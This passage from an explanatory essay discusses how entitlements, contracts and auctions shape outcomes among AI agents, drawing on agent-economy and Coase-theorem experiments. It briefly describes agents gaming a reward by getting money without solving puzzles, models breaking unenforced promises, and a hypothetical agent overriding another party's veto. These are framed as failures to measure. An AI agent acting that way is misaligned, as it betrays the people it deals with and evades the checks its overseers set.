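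Baum and Durdanovic then broke the property rights by picking each auction's winner at random, with chances proportional to the bids. An agent that owned the puzzle could now lose it to a lower bid, so the owner could no longer refuse to sell. In these runs, the agents never solved puzzles of more than six blocks, even with the counting function.

The random draw also put worse programs in charge, so bad moves may explain some of the fall from 200 blocks to six. Suppose one program would leave 51 blocks correct, 999 others would leave 50, and each bids the number it would leave. The ordinary auction always picks the best program, while the draw picks it about once in 1,000 auctions. A cleaner test would keep the highest bidder in charge and change only who receives the money.

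Two failures in the experiments with the money supply are better evidence that the payments themselves mattered. When programs could obtain money without solving puzzles, they learned to do that and stopped cooperating. When a tax drained too much money, the economy collapsed, leaving essentially random programs.

### An economy of language models

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built a successor from language-model agents. All the agents in an economy use the same underlying model, which does not change during training. They differ in their prompts, which specify when each agent should act and what it should do. Each agent also has a fixed bid and a balance of money. A step works as follows:

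1. Each agent checks whether the current situation matches its condition for acting.
2. Among those that match, the agent with the highest bid acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it.
3. The agent that has just acted collects any reward from the task.

For example, a planner might bid 4 and an executor 6, and the executor might earn a reward of 10 by finishing the task. The planner gains 6 − 4 = 2 because its work made the next step worth paying for, and the executor gains 10 − 6 = 4.

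Between tasks, agents pay rent, and the system removes any that go bankrupt. The system also adds variants of the richest agents and corrected versions of failed ones. It sets each newcomer's bid slightly above its rivals' so the newcomer wins the first auction it can enter, and then freezes the bid.

Qi and colleagues tested the economy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They started with planners, executors and verifiers based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, and limited each to short outputs. In the best run, accuracy rose from 15.9% to 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for a single agent that could attempt the whole problem. The mean across runs was 43.9%, so on average the economy did worse than the single agent.

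They also removed parts of the economy in a test on financial research. Each agent in the economy had only one of four tools, while the single agent had all four.

| Version | Mean accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No variations on successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| Single agent with every tool | 45.0% | 45.0% |

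The auction allocates the right to act, so of the changes tested, removing it comes closest to removing an entitlement. Doing so lowered the mean score by only 4.5 points, less than one question on a 20-question test. Stopping the supply of new agents hurt performance much more. The payments may still have helped, since they determine which agents get rich enough to copy, but this experiment does not isolate their effect.

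Comparing only the best runs can also make a rule look more important than it is. When Qi and colleagues changed the rent or the rewards on MATH, the best run's score fell by at least 10 points, but the mean score fell by only 2 to 5.

Another comparison removed the whole economy, on a task of reducing the cost of moving data between cloud services. The economy averaged a cost of 673 over three attempts, while repeated attempts by a team of agents without market selection never got below 999. This supports using auctions, payments and selection together, but doesn't show whether any one of them helps on its own.

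Hayek and its successor measure task performance under a shared reward, not safety among agents with opposed principals. All the agents ultimately earn their money from the same task, and none has a principal who loses when another agent succeeds, as B's does when A runs its batch. The software also moves the money and decides who acts, so the agents cannot ignore one another's rights.

### Removing a right but keeping contracts

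If the operator deleted B's veto from the database, the entitlement would pass to A rather than disappear. A would have the liberty to run its batch, and B could pay A to stop if the operator still enforced contracts.

Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, studied a similar change with people. They paired students and gave each 40 units of money. A token was worth 30 units to one student and nothing to the other. In the version with property rights, the student who had no use for the token owned it and could offer to sell it. In the version without them, the student who valued the token had it, but the other could take it or offer to leave it for a price. The experimenters enforced contracts in both versions.

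The students made a deal in 28 of 36 pairs with property rights and in 28 of 36 without them. The average asking prices were also close, at 21 and 20. Enforceable contracts seem to have mostly substituted for ownership, although a sample this small could miss a moderate difference. When the first holder had to earn the token by counting digits, 83% of pairs made a deal with property rights and 64% without, but the statistical evidence for this gap was weak.

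The operator should therefore run two removal tests, one that deletes the veto and one that also stops enforcing contracts. The second is likely to matter more for agents that break promises, as the models on CT-Bench often did when nothing enforced their promises.

### Swapping the holder

If the Coase theorem's invariance claim holds, the total should stay the same when the entitlement changes hands. This is hard to check outside a laboratory because, as Deryugina and colleagues point out, nobody can observe what would have happened if the other party had held the right.

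Hoffman and Spitzer (1982), in *The Coase Theorem*, created a situation where either party could hold it. Two students met in a room, and a coin toss made one of them the "controller", who could choose any row of a table like this one without the other's agreement:

| Choice | A receives | B receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $12 | $12 |
| 1 | $4 | $10 | $14 |
| 2 | $6 | $6 | $12 |
| 3 | $8 | $4 | $12 |
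| 4 | $9 | $2 | $11 |
| 5 | $10 | $1 | $11 |
| 6 | $11 | $0 | $11 |

Acting alone, A would choose 6 and B would choose 0. But the other student could offer the controller a share of the earnings, and the experimenters carried out any written agreement. If the students bargain well, they should choose 1 no matter who is in control, because that choice gives them the most to share.

Of 24 pairs of students, 23 chose the outcome with the largest total payoff. When students saw only their own payoffs but could talk about them, 19 of 20 pairs still did. The success rate was lowest in groups of three with two controllers and limited information, at nine of 15 groups.

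McAdams (1998), reviewing these experiments, noted that Hoffman and Spitzer had no comparison group that could not bargain. Glenn Harrison and Michael McKee added one in 1985. None of the 12 decisions made without side payments reached the largest total, but 15 of 17 did when the students could pay each other. The payments caused this difference, at least among students whom the experimenters had brought together and invited to bargain. McAdams cautions that neighbours in a real dispute may never think of making an offer. An operator should therefore include runs in which nobody prompts A's agent to negotiate.

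The students reached efficient totals but largely ignored the advantage that control gave them. A controller in A's position could take $11 without anyone's help, so should not have accepted less. Yet more than half of the 114 bargains in the 1982 study ended within a dollar of an equal split, which would leave that controller with about $7. In a later experiment, Hoffman and Spitzer had some students win control in a game and told them they had earned it. Nearly equal splits then made up 32% of bargains, compared with 61% among students who were not told this. Language models that habitually split gains evenly could also reach a good total, so an operator could not conclude from the total that they had taken the entitlement into account.

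A 1987 experiment by Don Coursey, Hoffman and Spitzer shows that swapping who is in control can reveal how often the need to make a deal prevents an efficient choice. Student B received $20 if student A held a bitter liquid in the mouth for 20 seconds, and nothing otherwise. A received $10 either way. Other students had valued avoiding the taste at about $4 on average, so tasting it was probably the efficient choice. When B was in control, B could impose the tasting without A's agreement, and all 22 pairs chose it. When A was in control, B had to offer A enough money to accept the taste, and 16 of 18 pairs chose it.

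A swap can also change how the parties divide the total without changing its size. In a 1988 experiment by Stewart Schwab, students negotiated labour contracts under a default rule that either let the company move work elsewhere or barred it from doing so. The default had no significant effect on how often they reached the efficient result on that issue, but union negotiators got better contracts overall when it favoured them.

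### A swap trial on the bulk queries

With software agents, an operator can repeat the same negotiation with either one holding the entitlement. In a hypothetical trial, A's batch is always worth 80, and the operator runs the negotiation 100 times under each rule.

| Holder | Results of 100 runs | Mean total |
|---|---|---|
| A may run | 90 reach 50, 10 reach 30 | 48 |
| B holds a veto | 60 reach 50, 40 reach 0 | 30 |

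When A holds the right, the batch always runs, but B's agent forgets to use the cache in ten runs. When B holds the veto, the agents fail to reach a deal in 40 runs, and in those the batch does not run. The total therefore depends on who holds the entitlement, contrary to the claim of invariance. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap of 18 is roughly 13 to 23, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

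Failed deals account for more than the whole gap of 18. If B's agent had used the cache equally often under both rules, losing 40% of the batches would have made the gap 0.4 × 48 = 19.2. The agent used the cache more often under the veto, in all 60 batches that ran, which reduced the gap by 1.2.

With A holding the right, the agents had no need to bargain, because the efficient action was the one A would take anyway. The mean of 48 is therefore not evidence that giving A the right made them bargain well. To test bargaining under A's right, the operator has to include batches worth 20, which B should pay A not to run. If the agents failed to make that deal 40% of the time too, and B always used the cache, the average would be 0.4 × (20 − 30) = −4. B's veto would give an average of zero, because it stops those batches without a deal.

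The better holder therefore depends on the mix of batches. If a share s of them is worth 80, A's right produces a higher average total when

48s − 4(1 − s) > 30s,

which means when s is greater than about 18%. An operator who expects mostly worthless batches should give B the veto, even though A's right did much better in the original trial.

### Changing the agents but keeping the rules

The swap trial shows that deals fail but not why. Suppose the log shows that A's agent never asked for consent in 25 of the 40 failures. In the other 15, B's agent rejected offers above 30, although accepting them would have left its principal better off. The operator can replace B's agent with a simple program that accepts any offer of at least 30 and uses the cache. If A's agent behaves as before, those 15 deals now succeed and the mean rises from 30 to 37.5. The other 25 failures come from A's agent,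 unless the rules make asking for consent too hard.

If several pairs of capable agents still fail, the operator should suspect the rules. The operator should also repeat the trial after telling each agent the other's values. A large improvement would suggest that private information, rather than poor planning, had blocked the deals.

Baum and Durdanovic tried similar economic rules with programs in four different languages, and the results showed how much the agents can matter. One version solved large block puzzles only when it received extra rewards for partial progress, and another was ineffective. The version described above solved large puzzles but not puzzles of arbitrary size, while the fourth learned a general solution. Good rules were not enough when the programs could not express or discover the right steps.

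Qi and colleagues also ran the MATH experiment with Gemma-2-9B as the underlying model. Accuracy rose from 4.2% to 45.1%, so the improvement was not limited to Llama. In the financial research economy, they added an agent with access to every tool. It briefly multiplied, then shrank back to a single agent while some of the specialists continued to grow. Broad access therefore did not let one agent take over, although the agents were still competing for a shared reward.

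For the database, the most informative test is to replace the agents with ones that care only about their own principal's gain. If the total gain stays high with these agents but falls sharply when the operator also removes the entitlements, the entitlements are responsible for much of it. If the total falls sharply while the entitlements are still in place, the earlier success depended on considerate agents.

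### A scorecard for the trial

The operator should record more than the total. The table below extends the swap trial, assuming that A pays 55 for each consent, each batch costs an outside user 10, and negotiating under the veto costs 2 per run. Values are averages per run, except for violations.

| Measure | A may run | B holds a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Total value to A's and B's principals | 48 | 30 |
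| Division between A's and B's principals | 80 and −32 | 15 and 15 |
| Attempted violations in 100 runs | 0 | 4, all blocked |
| Harm to outsiders | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of bargaining | 0 | 2 |

A's right still produces more value than the veto, 38 compared with 22, after subtracting outside harm and bargaining costs. But B's principal loses 32 per run under A's right and gains 15 under the veto. The operator cannot tell from the totals whether the extra value justifies this difference, especially if B's principal is poor or had relied on fast answers.

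Violations need a separate line because breaking a rule can increase the total. If A's agent had run the batch without consent in all 40 runs that ended without a deal, B would have had no cache and each run would have produced 80 − 50 = 30. The mean would have risen from 30 to 42, even though the veto had failed to protect B. The operator should also count blocked attempts, because they show what the agent might do if the check stopped working. The zero under A's right is not evidence of good behaviour, because that rule gives A's agent no veto to violate.

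To measure harm to outsiders, the operator has to record delays for every user, including those without agents. The measured burden of bargaining should include computing, waiting and the work of checking contracts, but not the value lost when deals fail, which the total already reflects.

The operator should decide before the trial how much harm and how many violations it will tolerate. Otherwise, it could choose whichever measure makes its preferred rule look best.
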